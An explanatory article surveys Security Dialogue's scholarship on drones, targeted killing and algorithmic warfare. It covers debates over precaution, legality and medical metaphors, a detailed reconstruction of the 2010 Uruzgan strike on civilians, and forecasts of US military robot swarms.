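# Drones and algorithmic warfare in the journal Security Dialogue

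## The journal and its articles on drones

*Security Dialogue* is a peer-reviewed journal about security, war and militarism, with six issues a year. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) owns and edits it. Since 2008 the journal has published about a dozen articles on drones, on the deliberate killing of individual suspects by states, and on the software and robots that armies and police forces use. The articles examine how killing a person far from any battlefield came to look normal, how people and machines pick that person out, and what drones do in the long hours when they aren't firing, but few assess whether these weapons work.

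### From peace proposals to critical security studies

The journal began in 1970 as the *Bulletin of Peace Proposals*. Its founding editor, Marek Thee, wanted to collect and compare practical plans for peace and development. As Wanneau recounts in *Security Dialogue on the Edge of International Security Studies*, Thee and his successor, Magne Barth, went to conferences, found people who knew about conflicts and got them to write articles, which were published without peer review.

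The journal took its present name in 1992, when Barth set out a programme for the years after the Cold War that covered economic and environmental security as well as military security. In 1994 the publisher Sage took a half share and the editors introduced peer review, though about a third of the content was still not reviewed. Under Pavel Baev, who took over in 1995, the journal accepted almost any work on security that met a scholarly standard.

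J. Peter Burgess replaced the whole editorial board in 2002 and came to favour articles that asked, and partly answered, the question "What is security?" Submissions rose so sharply that PRIO had to appoint associate editors. In 2006 the journal published a manifesto for critical approaches to security by a group of European scholars called the C.A.S.E. Collective. It drew several replies and a rejoinder. By then the journal was known for critical work, although Wanneau reports that the editors had some distaste for the label. They took their idea of critique from the French sociologist Luc Boltanski and thought of critical security studies as a cottage industry. Her account of these years relies heavily on an interview with the chief editor, so it is close to the editors' own view of the journal.

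*Critical security studies* is research that asks how people come to treat something as a threat, who does so and who is harmed as a result, instead of taking threats as given. A conventional researcher might study whether drone strikes weaken a militant group by counting its attacks before and after its leaders died, assuming that the group is the threat and that the dead belonged to it. A critical researcher would ask how a particular man became a target: which records were used to put him on a list, why his behaviour looked hostile to the people watching him, and what legal reasoning allowed the strike. These are separate questions, because strikes could weaken a group even if they were based on bad guesses about who belonged to it.

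Claudia Aradau succeeded Burgess as editor, and Mark Salter of the University of Ottawa took over in 2015. The editorship returned to Oslo on 1 January 2026, when, according to PRIO, Bruno Oliveira Martins became editor-in-chief, with Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert and Kristoffer Lidén as his deputies, while Marit Moe-Pryce stayed on as managing editor. Sage transferred the journal to Oxford University Press on the same day, according to the ISSN transfer record (2025). PRIO says the new publisher's website now holds the full archive.

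Two of the new editors have written on drones. Martins (2024), in *Drones, Technology, and the Normalization of Exceptionalism in Contemporary International Security*, argues that security technology develops faster than law and constitutions do, and that this gap weakens the means by which Western democracies hold their governments to account. He had earlier edited a forum on the European Union and armed drones for the journal *Global Affairs*. Jumbert, by contrast, approached drones through their humanitarian uses, the subject of *The Good Drone* (2018), a collection she edited with Kristin Bergtora Sandvik. A reviewer discussed the collection on the blog that PRIO runs for *Security Dialogue*.

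### The terms

A *drone* is an aircraft or other vehicle with no crew on board, steered remotely by a person or partly by software. The word covers wheeled police robots as well as military aircraft. Much of what military drones do is known as *ISTAR* (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance). Of these tasks, only target acquisition has an obvious link to shooting, and even then the drone may be finding a target for someone else's weapon.

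*Targeted killing* is a state's planned killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. It can involve any weapon, including a sniper's rifle. A drone strike on an unplanned target during a firefight is not a targeted killing, because the state did not choose the person in advance.

*Algorithmic warfare* is the use of software that sorts data to find, rank or track targets, whether or not a person gives the final order. Some scholars define it more broadly. The review article *Algorithmic Warfare*, for instance, includes all automated, autonomous and artificial intelligence technologies in international armed conflict. People often confuse two kinds of system. A *decision-support system* recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides, even if that person approves every name the software puts forward. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further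 human intervention once someone has activated it.

Two further terms come from social theory. *Biopolitics* was Michel Foucault's term for government that manages the life and health of populations, including vaccination, birth rates and clean water. It is relevant to killing because a government that justifies itself by protecting life can present certain deaths as part of that protection. An *assemblage* is a working arrangement of people, machines, rules and habits, which the researcher studies as a whole instead of through one part, such as the aircraft. For a drone strike, it would include the pilot, the analysts at their screens, the satellite link, the rules of engagement, and whatever habits lead a tired crew to see a group of men in a truck as fighters.

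### The articles and where they appeared

PRIO's *Our special issues and guest editors*, a selection that goes back to 2004, includes no special issue devoted to drones. Four issues came close to the subject. Aradau, Luis Lobo-Guerrero and Rens van Munster edited the April 2008 issue on technologies of risk, the methods states and firms use to try to calculate dangers in advance. It contained the earliest article in the set, *Extrajudicial Killing as Risk Management* by Kessler and Werner (2008). Marieke de Goede, Stephanie Simon and Marijn Hoijtink edited the October 2014 issue on preemption, or action against a threat that has not yet taken shape.

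The February 2017 issue was about algorithms. Its editors, Amoore and Raley (2017), framed the theme around knowledge, decision and sovereignty in their introduction, *Securing with algorithms*. The next article, *Embodying Algorithmic War* (Wilcox, 2017), is about the killing of 23 people in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. In 2020, Antoine Bousquet, Jairus Grove and Nisha Shah edited *Becoming War*, an issue on war itself.

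The other drone articles appeared outside these four issues and seem more like separate contributions than parts of a programme. *The Ambivalence of Assassination* (Grayson, 2012) and *Prescription Drones* (Schwarz, 2016) both use biopolitics to explain how liberal states come to accept targeted killing. *Killer drones* (Sauer and Schörnig, 2012) starts from the much more conventional theory of the democratic peace, which tries to explain why democracies rarely fight one another. *Robot Wars* (Shaw, 2017) considers the prospect of autonomous machines, and *The emergence of lethal surveillance* (Kindervater, 2016) covers history as far back as the First World War.

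The first articles on policing appeared in 2019, and both concern the same event. During a stand-off in Dallas in 2016, police killed a gunman, Micah Johnson, by sending in a remote-controlled bomb-disposal vehicle carrying a pound of explosive. Bradley (2019), in a manuscript titled *Lethal Force*, examines the legal doctrine that permitted this. Davis (2019), in *Theorizing the advent of weaponized drones as techniques of domestic paramilitary policing*, uses the case to test whether theories of the military drone hold domestically. The last two articles cover countries other than the United States: Israel in *Assembling Israeli Drone Warfare* (Borg, 2021) and Switzerland in *Policing with the Drone* (Klauser, 2022).

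| Article | Object | Kind of evidence | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler and Werner 2008 | Targeted killing in the war on terror | Legal and political arguments | States justify killing by the risk a person poses, more than by what the person has done |
| Grayson 2012 | Targeted killing in liberal societies | Political theory and cultural analysis | Liberal culture abhors assassination and also makes room for it |
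| Sauer and Schörnig 2012 | Democracies' demand for unmanned systems | Democratic peace theory | The traits that make democracies wary of war also draw them to drones |
| Schwarz 2016 | US drone strikes | Official language, political theory | Medical metaphors make killing look like treatment |
| Kindervater 2016 | Drones from the world wars to the 1990s | Archives | Watching and killing have merged into one practice |
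| Wilcox 2017 | The Uruzgan killings of 2010 | One case, feminist theory | Software, images and emotion together mark out bodies by gender and race |
| Shaw 2017 | Future US military robots | Military plans, open speculation | Swarms and autonomous robots will change where and how the US fights |
| Bradley 2019 | The Dallas police killing | US law, political philosophy | The state's claim to kill its own citizens is older than the robot |
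| Davis 2019 | Armed police drones | The Dallas case, drone theory | The armed police drone belongs to a new neoliberal style of rule |
| Borg 2021 | Israeli military drones | Interviews | Lasting surveillance is as central as the strike |
| Klauser 2022 | Swiss police drones | Fieldwork with police | Drones make the air a space for police to use and control |

Some of the claims are more confident than the evidence warrants. Only Borg and Klauser gathered material from people who work with drones, and only Kindervater used archives to write a history. Most of the others use theory to interpret official statements, laws or a single well-documented case. This is a reasonable way to study how states talk about killing, but a less reliable way to learn what happens in an operations room. The publication dates also limit what the articles cover. Six of the eleven appeared between 2016 and 2019,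 when the typical object of study was a large American aircraft over a country with no air defences, and none deals with the mass use of small, cheap drones in Ukraine after February 2022.

Later work in the journal has approached the subject indirectly. For one article, summarised on the blog that PRIO hosts, researchers spent six months studying 19 military-themed videogames, watching hours of gameplay footage and reading fan forums. Many players first learn from such games that software might choose targets in war, and the stories present this as a threat to humanity. But players don't enjoy facing robots that kill them at once, so developers weaken the machines. Players then get used to destroying them by the dozen, and the warning loses much of its force. The same blog introduces a special issue on technology and security in Latin American and Caribbean cities, whose editors, Frank Müller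 and Matthew Richmond, study how devices depart from their designers' purposes.

### Rank, citations and influence

The journal's rank depends on which journals it is compared with. Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* places it 922nd among 6,918 social science journals in 2026, in the top 14 per cent, but these journals come from fields with very different citation habits. Among international relations journals alone, Wanneau places it 12th of 82 in the early 2010s, and PRIO reported that it came ninth in a later ranking by the data company Clarivate. Its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations in a year to articles from the previous two years, was then 2.710. PRIO's *About the journal* now describes it as highly ranked without giving a figure.

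Rankless's profile of *Security Dialogue*, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, showed 27,100 citations to about 1,100 papers in November 2026, or some 25 per paper. Its coverage starts in 1989 and so leaves out most of the *Bulletin* years. The eleven articles in the table make up about one per cent of those papers. Terrorism and political violence, the profile's main topic closest to targeted killing, accounts for 74 papers, compared with 259 on international relations and foreign policy. None of the ten most active authors in the profile wrote any of the eleven articles, though two of them, Aradau and Amoore, edited two of the special issues. Drones are therefore a minor topic for the journal, and its average of 25 citations per paper does not indicate how often scholars cite Schwarz or Wilcox.

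The reviewer of Mike Hill's *On Posthuman War* in PRIO's *Book Review* cites Wilcox to contrast her work with Hill's, not to signal agreement. Hill argues that computation in war goes beyond categories such as race and gender, which are central to Wilcox's account.

Effects on policy are even harder to infer from such figures. Evidence of them would have to come from elsewhere, such as a parliamentary inquiry that relied on one of the articles or a targeting rule that officials rewrote because of it. Some authors sought readers outside universities. Sauer and Schörnig belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who campaign for limits on military robots, and *On Democracies and Drones* (Sauer, 2012) presented their article on the group's website in the month it came out. This shows an attempt to reach campaigners, but not whether anyone in a defence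 ministry took notice. PRIO, introducing an anniversary issue on the practice of critique, conceded that critique "frequently has normative ambitions but few ways to actualize them". Thee had set the *Bulletin* a harder test than citations, wanting it to "move public opinion and governments to genuine action for peaceful change", and after 18 years he judged that it had only partly succeeded.

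## How targeted killing is made acceptable

In 1976 President Gerald Ford issued an executive order forbidding anyone working for the United States government to take part in assassination. A later version is still in force, yet for more than two decades the same government has chosen individual people and killed them. Kessler and Werner, Grayson, and Schwarz all try to explain how officials, lawyers and voters in a liberal state can accept both the ban and the killings.

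### Killing as precaution

Kessler and Werner start from the language of risk, danger and, most of all, precaution that officials used to justify the "war on terror". Precaution means acting against a grave harm before anyone can prove that it is coming. President George W. Bush told graduating cadets at West Point in June 2002 that those who wait for threats "to fully materialize" will "have waited too long". The sociologist Susanne Krasmann (2012) quotes this line in *Targeted Killing and Its Law*.

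The justification for a precautionary killing is a forecast of what someone will do rather than proof of what they have done. In a criminal court, the prosecutor has to show what the accused did. In war, soldiers may shoot an enemy soldier because he belongs to the other army, whatever he has done himself, but may shoot civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

When a forecast is used to justify a killing, older distinctions become less clear. Kessler and Werner argue that the language of precaution blurs the lines between public and private, peace and war, and combatant and civilian. *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing* (Blum and Heymann, 2010) describes a hypothetical case that shows how this can happen. American intelligence services have reliable information that a known man is plotting an attack on the United States from a country with weak law enforcement.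 Officials could ask that country to arrest him, but the plot might succeed before anyone found and extradited him. Because he is a private person planning a crime, he would normally be a matter for the police. If officials call him an enemy instead, he becomes a party to a war, and the war extends to wherever he is, even a town where nobody is fighting. Although he wears no uniform and may be asleep at home when the missile arrives, he also no longer counts as a civilian.

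They conclude that killing becomes a form of risk management, beyond the established ways of holding officials responsible. A forecast would make officials harder to hold responsible because an inquest can find out whether a dead man had a gun, but not whether he would have bombed a train the following spring. If no bombing happens, officials can point to that as evidence that the strike worked. Blum and Heymann's case also starts from "reliable information", and an outsider would want to check that it is reliable.

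Krasmann prefers the word "threats" to "risks". An insurer can estimate a risk from past claims and later check whether the estimate was accurate. Officials who fear a catastrophic attack have few past cases to count, so they have to imagine what might happen. On this view, the term "risk management" makes the practice sound more calculable than it is. Krasmann's correction still strengthens Kessler and Werner's argument about accountability, because an imagined attack is even harder to audit than a statistic.

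### Outside the law or inside it

Krasmann's larger argument is that the law itself has absorbed targeted killing. She disagrees with critics, who often say that states do it outside the law or that an emergency exception has slowly become routine. She sees law as a practice too, consisting of what judges, officials and scholars do when they interpret rules, and of the knowledge they accept while doing so, such as an intelligence report that someone is dangerous. If officials decide that an "imminent" threat includes a plot with no known date, and enough lawyers then base their arguments on that reading, even to limit it, a killing that was once plainly illegal becomes arguable and may end up permitted. Krasmann calls targeted killing a security *dispositif*, Foucault's term for a set of rules, techniques and kinds of knowledge through which governments manage uncertain events.

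Israel is a good test of the two positions. In December 2006 its Supreme Court ruled on a petition against the army's killings of Palestinian militants, and set conditions for the practice instead of prohibiting it. Krasmann mentions the tactic of "knocking on the roof", in which the army complies with the ruling by warning civilians before a drone strike. Here an established mechanism of accountability led to regulated killing. Krasmann would expect this outcome, and it counts against Kessler and Werner if they mean their conclusion to cover every state.

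The American case fits Kessler and Werner's argument better. In *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy*, John Brennan (2012) described how the Obama administration approved strikes away from the battlefield. Counterterrorism professionals proposed a name, lawyers reviewed it, and very senior officials decided, with no judge involved. A killing could therefore be lawful on the government's own reading of the law and still escape independent review, in which case Krasmann is right about the rules and Kessler and Werner are right about who checks them. They still differ over remedies. If the problem is a lack of courts, involving judges should restrain the killing, but Krasmann's account suggests that judges may mostly refine the permission to kill.

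Her claim that targeted killing has gained legal approval is weak, because it is unclear whose approval would be enough. *Lethal sterility*, a study of the Obama administration's legal speeches, suggests that approval could come through customary international law, which grows out of what states do and the legal opinions they give for doing it. The administration supplied both, but custom also requires other states to accept the practice. Schweiger (2019) reports in *The Lure of Novelty* that in 2016 a British parliamentary committee was still pressing its government to clarify which law it thought applied. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* describes states combining several doctrines to stretch the idea of armed conflict and so avoid the stricter rules of human rights law. They would have little need to do this if the law already clearly allowed the killings.

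### An ambivalent liberal culture

Grayson also thinks that the boundaries of law can expand to allow targeted killing, but he argues that studying law alone misses the culture that makes such killing look like common sense. The ambivalence in the title of his 2012 article is old. Liberal societies despise the assassin, who kills by stealth someone who has had neither a trial nor a chance to fight, but they also tell stories in which one treacherous killing saves a whole people. In his later book, Grayson discusses the biblical Book of Judith, whose heroine enters an enemy general's tent, beheads him while he is drunk and is praised when she returns home. The American ban on assassination has some of the same ambivalence. It doesn't define the term, and lawyers have argued ever since about which killings fall outside it.

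Biopolitics, which lets a state present a killing as protection for its population, helps to explain how the permission can outweigh the disgust. Foucault thought that such a state divides people into groups, so that the death of those it considers dangerous seems to strengthen everyone else. An essay from Telos Press applies this argument to drones. But officials can't work out from a general duty to protect life who counts as dangerous, or which way of killing them is decent, so they also draw on culture.

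Grayson's *Cultural Politics of Targeted Killing* (2016) develops the argument at length. Only a tenth of its text had appeared before, in the 2012 article and a shorter piece from the same year. Tom Vaughan, reviewing the book in 2017, counted six parts of liberal culture that make targeted killing possible. They include stories that legitimate violence, the value that modern economies place on speed and automation, and beliefs about what one may do to outsiders. Gender is another, since "assassination" sounds sly and dishonourable, which the culture codes as feminine, while "targeted killing" sounds like the work of warriors. Vaughan particularly admired a chapter that connects drone strikes with modern management, including just-in-time delivery and the removal of middle layers. He also found the book's use of concepts scattershot and thought it relied too heavily on other scholars.

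Schweiger's evidence complicates Grayson's contrast between the two terms. She searched more than 900 UN Security Council debates from 2000 to 2016, along with other UN papers, for words such as "targeted", "assassination" and "drone". Some speakers used "targeted killing" to praise precise attacks on combatants. Others used it to condemn crimes, such as the killing of journalists or Taliban attacks on civilians, and still others to name a supposedly new kind of force between war and policing. Since the term was not always flattering, Grayson's contrast probably fits American and Israeli officials better than it fits diplomats in general.

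States without a liberal culture also carry out targeted killings. Lledo-Ferrer and van Puyvelde (2020), in *Assassination*, examined six assassinations since 2010 that democratic or authoritarian governments had sponsored. Grayson can answer that he is explaining how liberal societies come to accept the practice. Secrecy is a harder problem for his argument. *Remote killing?* draws attention to the role of covertness in American involvement in assassination, and a government that hides a killing doesn't need the public's approval beforehand. It would still need willing officials, whose assumptions a historian can sometimes recover. *The Assassination Culture of Imperial Britain, 1909–1979* (2013) uses archives to trace how the British state habitually characterised the conspiracies against it, and how that habit governed its response to assassination. Similar work on the officials who order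 killings would test Grayson's argument much better than studying speeches does.

### Surgeons and tumours

Schwarz focuses on medical metaphors, which present the political community as a body, terrorism as its cancer and the drone as a surgical instrument. Experts diagnose the disease and prescribe the treatment, which leaves everyone else only the technical question of how cleanly they can operate. Schwarz says that this *adiaphorizes* the killing, meaning that it removes the act from moral judgment. She argues that the metaphors rest on a confusion between a technology and a practice, in which people attribute the weapon's qualities to the killing.

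Her phrase for the official picture of drones, "surgical, ethical and wise", closely matches the wording of the speech in which Brennan described how strikes were approved. He argued in turn that the strikes were legal, ethical and wise. Brennan gave the speech in Washington on 30 April 2012, as President Obama's counterterrorism adviser. According to *U.S Government Admits to Drone Attacks* (Global Issues, 2012), it was the first official public discussion of the drone programme.

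To show that the strikes were ethical, he went through four principles from the law of war. Necessity requires a target with military value, and he said that members of al-Qa'ida were legitimate targets just as German and Japanese commanders had been in the Second World War. Distinction means aiming only at military targets, and proportionality means that the harm to civilians must not be excessive for the advantage gained. On both, he talked mainly about the aircraft, saying it was hard to imagine a tool that could better reduce the risk to civilians. He then said that the strikes met the principle of humanity, which rules out unnecessary suffering, for the same reason. This is the confusion Schwarz describes, since a missile's accuracy has no bearing on whether its crew chose the right person to aim at.

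Brennan later compared the strikes to surgery when explaining why they were wise. Their "surgical precision", he said, made it possible to remove "the cancerous tumor called an al-Qa'ida terrorist" while limiting damage to the surrounding tissue. The comparison leaves no room for surrender or trial, since a tumour can do neither, and it makes sparing the target look like a doctor's negligence. It also treats bystanders as tissue, some of which any surgeon expects to lose. It leaves out the consent a surgeon normally needs from the patient, since the people living around the target, in Pakistan or Yemen, had no say in the operation.

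Other parts of the speech fit Schwarz's argument less well. Brennan said that killing a chosen person from thousands of miles away "raises profound questions", and that officials considered whether they should kill someone as well as whether they legally could. So he had not reduced ethics entirely to technique, but he had given the moral judgement to experts who met in private, which is the other part of Schwarz's complaint.

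Mother Jones, in *What Obama's Counterterrorism Chief Won't Say About Drone Strikes* (2012), pointed out that he defended strikes on specific al-Qa'ida suspects but avoided discussing the more controversial "signature strikes", in which officials select targets by a pattern of behaviour. The image of surgery assumes a firm diagnosis, but in a signature strike the crew may not know the name of the person they are about to kill.

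The article belongs to a longer project. Schwarz's doctoral thesis, *The biopolitical condition* (2013), had already used the philosopher Hannah Arendt to argue that a politics devoted to preserving life leaves little room for ethics as a continuing responsibility. *Death machines* (Schwarz, 2018) extended the argument to automated and autonomous weapons, and its seventh chapter is titled "Prescription drones". In a review of the book, Joanna Frew of Drone Wars UK lists more of the official phrases that Schwarz collected, including "sick society" and "curing Afghanistan". Schwarz still holds the view, and says in *Elke Schwarz*, an interview with TANK, that people often conflate efficiency with ethics.

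### The case for precise weapons

Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, argues that using drones can be a moral duty. Under what he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, a commander who orders someone to do something good must not expose that person to deadly danger that does nothing to help. If an attack is justified and a drone would carry it out as well as a crewed aircraft, it would therefore be wrong to risk a pilot's life over the target when an operator in Nevada could carry out the attack without that risk. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's remark that drones are merely "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving soldiers away from their enemies. Anyone who accepts artillery therefore needs a further reason to object to drones. Brennan made a similar argument about protecting civilians, comparing drones with much larger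 bombs and suggesting that a pilot at a safe distance might see the target more clearly.

Schwarz doesn't refute this comparison. If a strike is going to happen anyway, a small, accurate missile should kill fewer bystanders than a large bomb, whether or not officials describe it in medical language. In Frew's account, she answers that defenders of drones treat the war as inevitable and then discuss how best to fight it, when they should still be asking whether to kill at all. This is a fair reply to Strawser, whose principle applies only to justified missions and doesn't help decide which missions are justified. Schwarz doesn't supply a rule for that either, and she rejects the idea that ethics is a fixed set of rules.

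Precise weapons could increase total civilian deaths if they lead governments to kill more often. If a new weapon halves the civilian deaths in each strike but governments carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. Sauer and Schörnig's argument about the appeal of drones to democracies gives some reason to expect more strikes. So do Krasmann and Weber (2015), who observe that the promise of precision appeals to a liberal wish to limit force and so helps to connect the drone with the idea of targeted killing. Strawser could accept this and reply that the fault lies with governments that order unjustified strikes. Researchers cannot measure the size of the effect by interpreting speeches, because that requires data on the numbers of strikes and deaths.

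### What official language can show

The same limit applies to the claim that language made the policy possible, and the dates count against the simplest version of that claim. *Lethal sterility* observes that Obama's officials gave their speeches when critics were challenging the programme's legality and most of the killing was taking place. The administration had already stepped up the strikes before Brennan mentioned tumours in public, so his words can't have started them, though they may have made them easier to continue. The surgical metaphor also predates US armed drones. Zenko (2012), in *Targeted Killings and Unanswered Questions*, set Brennan's sentence beside one from 1992 by General Colin Powell, then the country's most senior officer, who said that when people told him "surgical" he headed for the bunker. Powell's remark shows that the metaphor didn't persuade everyone who heard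 it.

A careful reading can still establish which reasons officials gave in public, what they left out and what they assumed. Schweiger's method can establish more, because it follows a term through dated documents. She finds that Israel and the United States were already defending similar killings in the 1980s and 1990s, under names such as "assassination in self-defence". She also argues that the newer term played an important role in promoting claims that lawyers had long considered unlawful. That role is hard to measure, because her history shows that both governments had made much the same claims without the term.

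When accused of guessing at officials' motives, scholars who study political language often reply that words can have effects no speaker intends. That answers the charge, but they still need evidence that the words affected somebody. Such evidence is easiest to find in law, where an official legal opinion can itself contribute to a new rule. To test the effect on public opinion, a researcher could describe the same strike to two groups, using medical terms for one and plain terms for the other, and compare how many people approve. To study the effect on the officials who choose the targets, historians would need the records of their meetings, most of which governments keep secret.

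## Algorithms, human judgement and military robots

In their introduction to the 2017 special issue on algorithms, Amoore and Raley describe security decisions as the joint work of people and machines, which makes it hard to say who decided, or when. In their view, people who argue about armed drones often overlook how targeting works by asking whether a human or a computer makes the decision to kill.

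### What reaches the analyst

Amoore and Raley's main idea is that algorithms determine what to bring "to the surface of attention". An intelligence agency collects far more phone records, text and video than its staff could review, so software sorts the material and passes a small part to an analyst. The data-mining programs of 2001 mostly looked for patterns in past transactions that people could turn into rules for spotting later ones. Newer machine-learning systems can find their own rules without a fixed list of what counts as a threat. The analyst acts on the result but, according to Amoore and Raley, has no meaningful way to inspect how the software reached it.

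Suppose that software sorts through a million phone users, 100 of whom are couriers for a militant group. An engineer sets it to flag 90 of the couriers, but it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. An analyst then receives about 10,000 names, fewer than one in a hundred of which belongs to a courier. A stricter setting might catch only 50 couriers but wrongly flag just one innocent person in 10,000. The list would then have about 150 names, a third of them couriers. Whoever chooses the setting decides how many innocent people will come under suspicion, perhaps years before an analyst looks at any of them.

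Amoore and Raley list other choices that people build into an algorithm, such as which data to train it on and how to test it before use. They doubt the safeguard that many critics of autonomous weapons want to keep, a "human in the loop" who must approve each action, because that person decides only after many others have shaped the choice.

Amoore and Raley also borrow an argument from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles about the *posthuman*. In her tradition, the word means that human thought depends on bodies, tools and surroundings, so nobody reasons as a self-contained individual. They see a danger in treating drone pilots and analysts, who already view the world through software, as the independent decision-makers of liberal theory.

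This helps to explain why adding a human signature may change little, but it leaves open who should answer for a mistaken killing, a question Amoore and Raley raise but don't settle. Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber address it in a paper whose opening the geographer Derek Gregory quotes in *Tracking and targeting*. They agree that people and machines act inseparably in modern war, but insist that law and politics must still define human responsibility. An engineer could then be held responsible for a reckless setting and a commander for a reckless order.

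### The attack in Uruzgan

Wilcox explores the same theme through a single attack. On 21 February 2010, two US helicopters fired on three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan after a Predator drone had followed them for almost four hours. Everyone they killed was a civilian. Wilcox puts the number of dead at 23, which the anti-war campaigner David Swanson says is the survivors' count. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead and 12 wounded.

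Scholars know the case well because the US Army released its investigation after a freedom of information request, and the *Los Angeles Times* put a transcript of the crew's conversation online in 2011. Gregory (2017) points out in *Bodies on the ground* that two well-known books on drones open with this attack.

A US special forces team and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police had landed before dawn near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that fighters were gathering to attack them. When a gunship's crew noticed vehicles heading towards the village, the Predator crew, at an air base in Nevada, began to follow the vehicles. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat window. The drone's pilot relayed information by radio to an air controller in Khod, who kept the ground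 commander informed.

*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, Gregory's reconstruction from the investigation, follows the conversation minute by minute. At 5.34 a.m. the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw a man with a rifle, and the crew began to call the passengers "MAMs", for military-aged males. Two minutes later the screeners reported at least one child. The camera operator didn't believe it, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but slow to report rifles. When the screeners reported two children, the pilot told the controller that there were two "possible" children. Soon after, the crew saw what looked like a scuffle at the back of a truck, and the pilot reported the possible use of human shields.

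Holder writes in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* that the screeners, the crew and the controller negotiated until they had reclassified the children as "adolescents", a category that restricted an attack much less. The controller remarked that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. *Hellfire from Paradise Ranch* quotes the pilot relaying the screeners' tally of 21 military-aged males, two possible children and no females. But one of the women on board later recalled that men and women had both got out to pray at dawn. The crew had watched that stop and taken the praying as a sign that the passengers were Taliban.

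At 8.46 the helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which by then were 21 kilometres from the village and had been driving away from it for almost three hours. Looking at the survivors, the camera operator said that one was wearing jewellery like a girl, but insisted that it wasn't a girl. Someone reported women within six minutes of the strike and children within 25. The passengers were unarmed Hazaras, members of an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted, travelling together in the dark for safety.

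Wilcox argues that drone warfare *produces* gendered and racialized bodies, in that people and equipment place someone in a category before anyone decides whether to kill that person. The label "military-aged male" combines guesses about sex and age, and the crew added a guess about intent. Once they had applied the label, ordinary behaviour looked like evidence of hostile intent. They suspected the passengers of hiding guns under their traditional Afghan clothes, so even the failure to see a weapon counted against the passengers. The crew's interpretations of Afghan dress and Muslim prayer racialized the people they were watching.

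Wilcox argues that algorithms, images and emotion all contribute to this sorting, which results in a *necropolitics* of massacre. The philosopher Achille Mbembe coined that word, as a counterpart to biopolitics, for power that works by deciding who may live and who must die. Wilcox also argues that gender remains in the system and helps to select the people it kills, contrary to the suggestion sometimes made by defenders of security algorithms that calculation will remove prejudice from decisions.

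The transcript supports much of this, but it's an odd choice for an article about algorithms. In *Tracking and targeting*, Gregory finds little sign of metadata or algorithms in the case. People watched a video and decided that the movements on it looked hostile, which made the attack, in effect, a signature strike. Uruzgan therefore supports Wilcox's argument about images and emotion much better than her argument about software. She could reply that the crew followed a kind of rule when they treated a man in a vehicle at night as a fighter. But if "algorithm" covers any habit of mind, the word no longer separates prejudice in a crew from prejudice in a program, and the two need different remedies. An inspector can test a program, but not a tired crew, on thousands of old videos.

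Holder has a different objection, to how scholars use the transcript. It combines the crew's intercom with their radio traffic, so it includes everything the crew said and heard but only those of the controller's words that he spoke to them. This makes the crew seem central to the decision, but Holder thinks they were peripheral, since the ground commander authorised the attack, the helicopters carried it out and the timing appears to have surprised the crew. The Army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, blamed the crew's conduct but also poor command posts, the ground commander's decision and loosely defined terms. A second investigator thought McHale had put too much emphasis on the crew.

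Much went wrong that the transcript doesn't cover. At the headquarters in Kandahar, the officer on watch had been in the job for three weeks, and the more senior officers were asleep. The ground commander had asked for a precautionary form of air support, used when troops expect a fight, but by the time the request reached the helicopter crews, they believed that troops were already fighting. This doesn't clear the drone crew, but Uruzgan better illustrates Amoore and Raley's scattered decision than the prejudice of a few men at their screens.

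Some of the people involved resisted the crew's interpretation. After the shift changed at Kandahar, an officer called in a military lawyer, and the staff agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles and find out who was in them. They had access to the same video as the crew. Any account in which people and machines together produce a target has to allow for this disagreement, because a faster phone call might have saved the passengers.

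### Does computation leave race and gender behind?

Mike Hill's *On Posthuman War* (2022) gives computation a much larger role than Wilcox does. Italo Brandimarte explains in a 2023 review published by PRIO that Hill studies military uses of demography, anthropology and brain science. Hill thinks these methods turn people into quantities, and that fixed identities matter less as the calculations become finer. For example, he argues that as the US census adds ethnic categories, their possible combinations multiply, and the state comes to see identity as fluid and every citizen as a potential target. In his account, race and gender are then too coarse to describe what the computer is doing.

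Brandimarte doubts that computation was ever neutral. Slave traders reduced Black people to entries in an inventory, and he cites scholars who see a similar logic in predictive policing. People have long used numbers to enforce race, so the use of numbers doesn't show that race has stopped mattering.

The Uruzgan case supports Wilcox in one respect, because the categories that mattered there were as coarse as "male" and "adolescent". But the crew were watching blurred video, while Hill is concerned with systems that combine many kinds of data. A fair test of his view would compare the people such a system flags with the population it searches. If it flagged men of one ethnic group far more often than their conduct could explain, Hill's finer calculation would have produced the result Wilcox describes, even if nobody had entered anything about race.

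### Shaw's robot empire

*Robot Wars* (Shaw, 2017) looks to the future, drawing mainly on plans and forecasts by the US armed forces, their advisers and think-tanks. These include a 2014 report on war in the "robotic age" by Shawn Brimley and Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense a few months later. The plans belong to the Pentagon's third offset strategy, announced in November 2014, which was meant to preserve the US military lead through robots and artificial intelligence. The first two offset strategies had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and on stealth and satellite navigation from the 1970s, to make up for the Soviet Union's larger forces.

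Shaw expects swarms to change how the United States fights. A swarm is a group of small drones that coordinate with one another, so the group can survive losing many of them. For decades American forces replaced numbers with precision, but he thinks cheap robots will make numbers decisive again. One of his sources imagines billions of insect-sized drones.

He also predicts that a "Roboworld" will replace America's worldwide network of large bases. He cites an estimate of about 800 bases, many of them housing soldiers, in some 80 countries. Drones need less space and fewer people on site, and some of the newer sites, known as lily pads, are little more than a runway linked by satellite to pilots elsewhere. Drones released 5 per cent of the US Air Force's weapons in Afghanistan in 2011 and 56 per cent in 2015.

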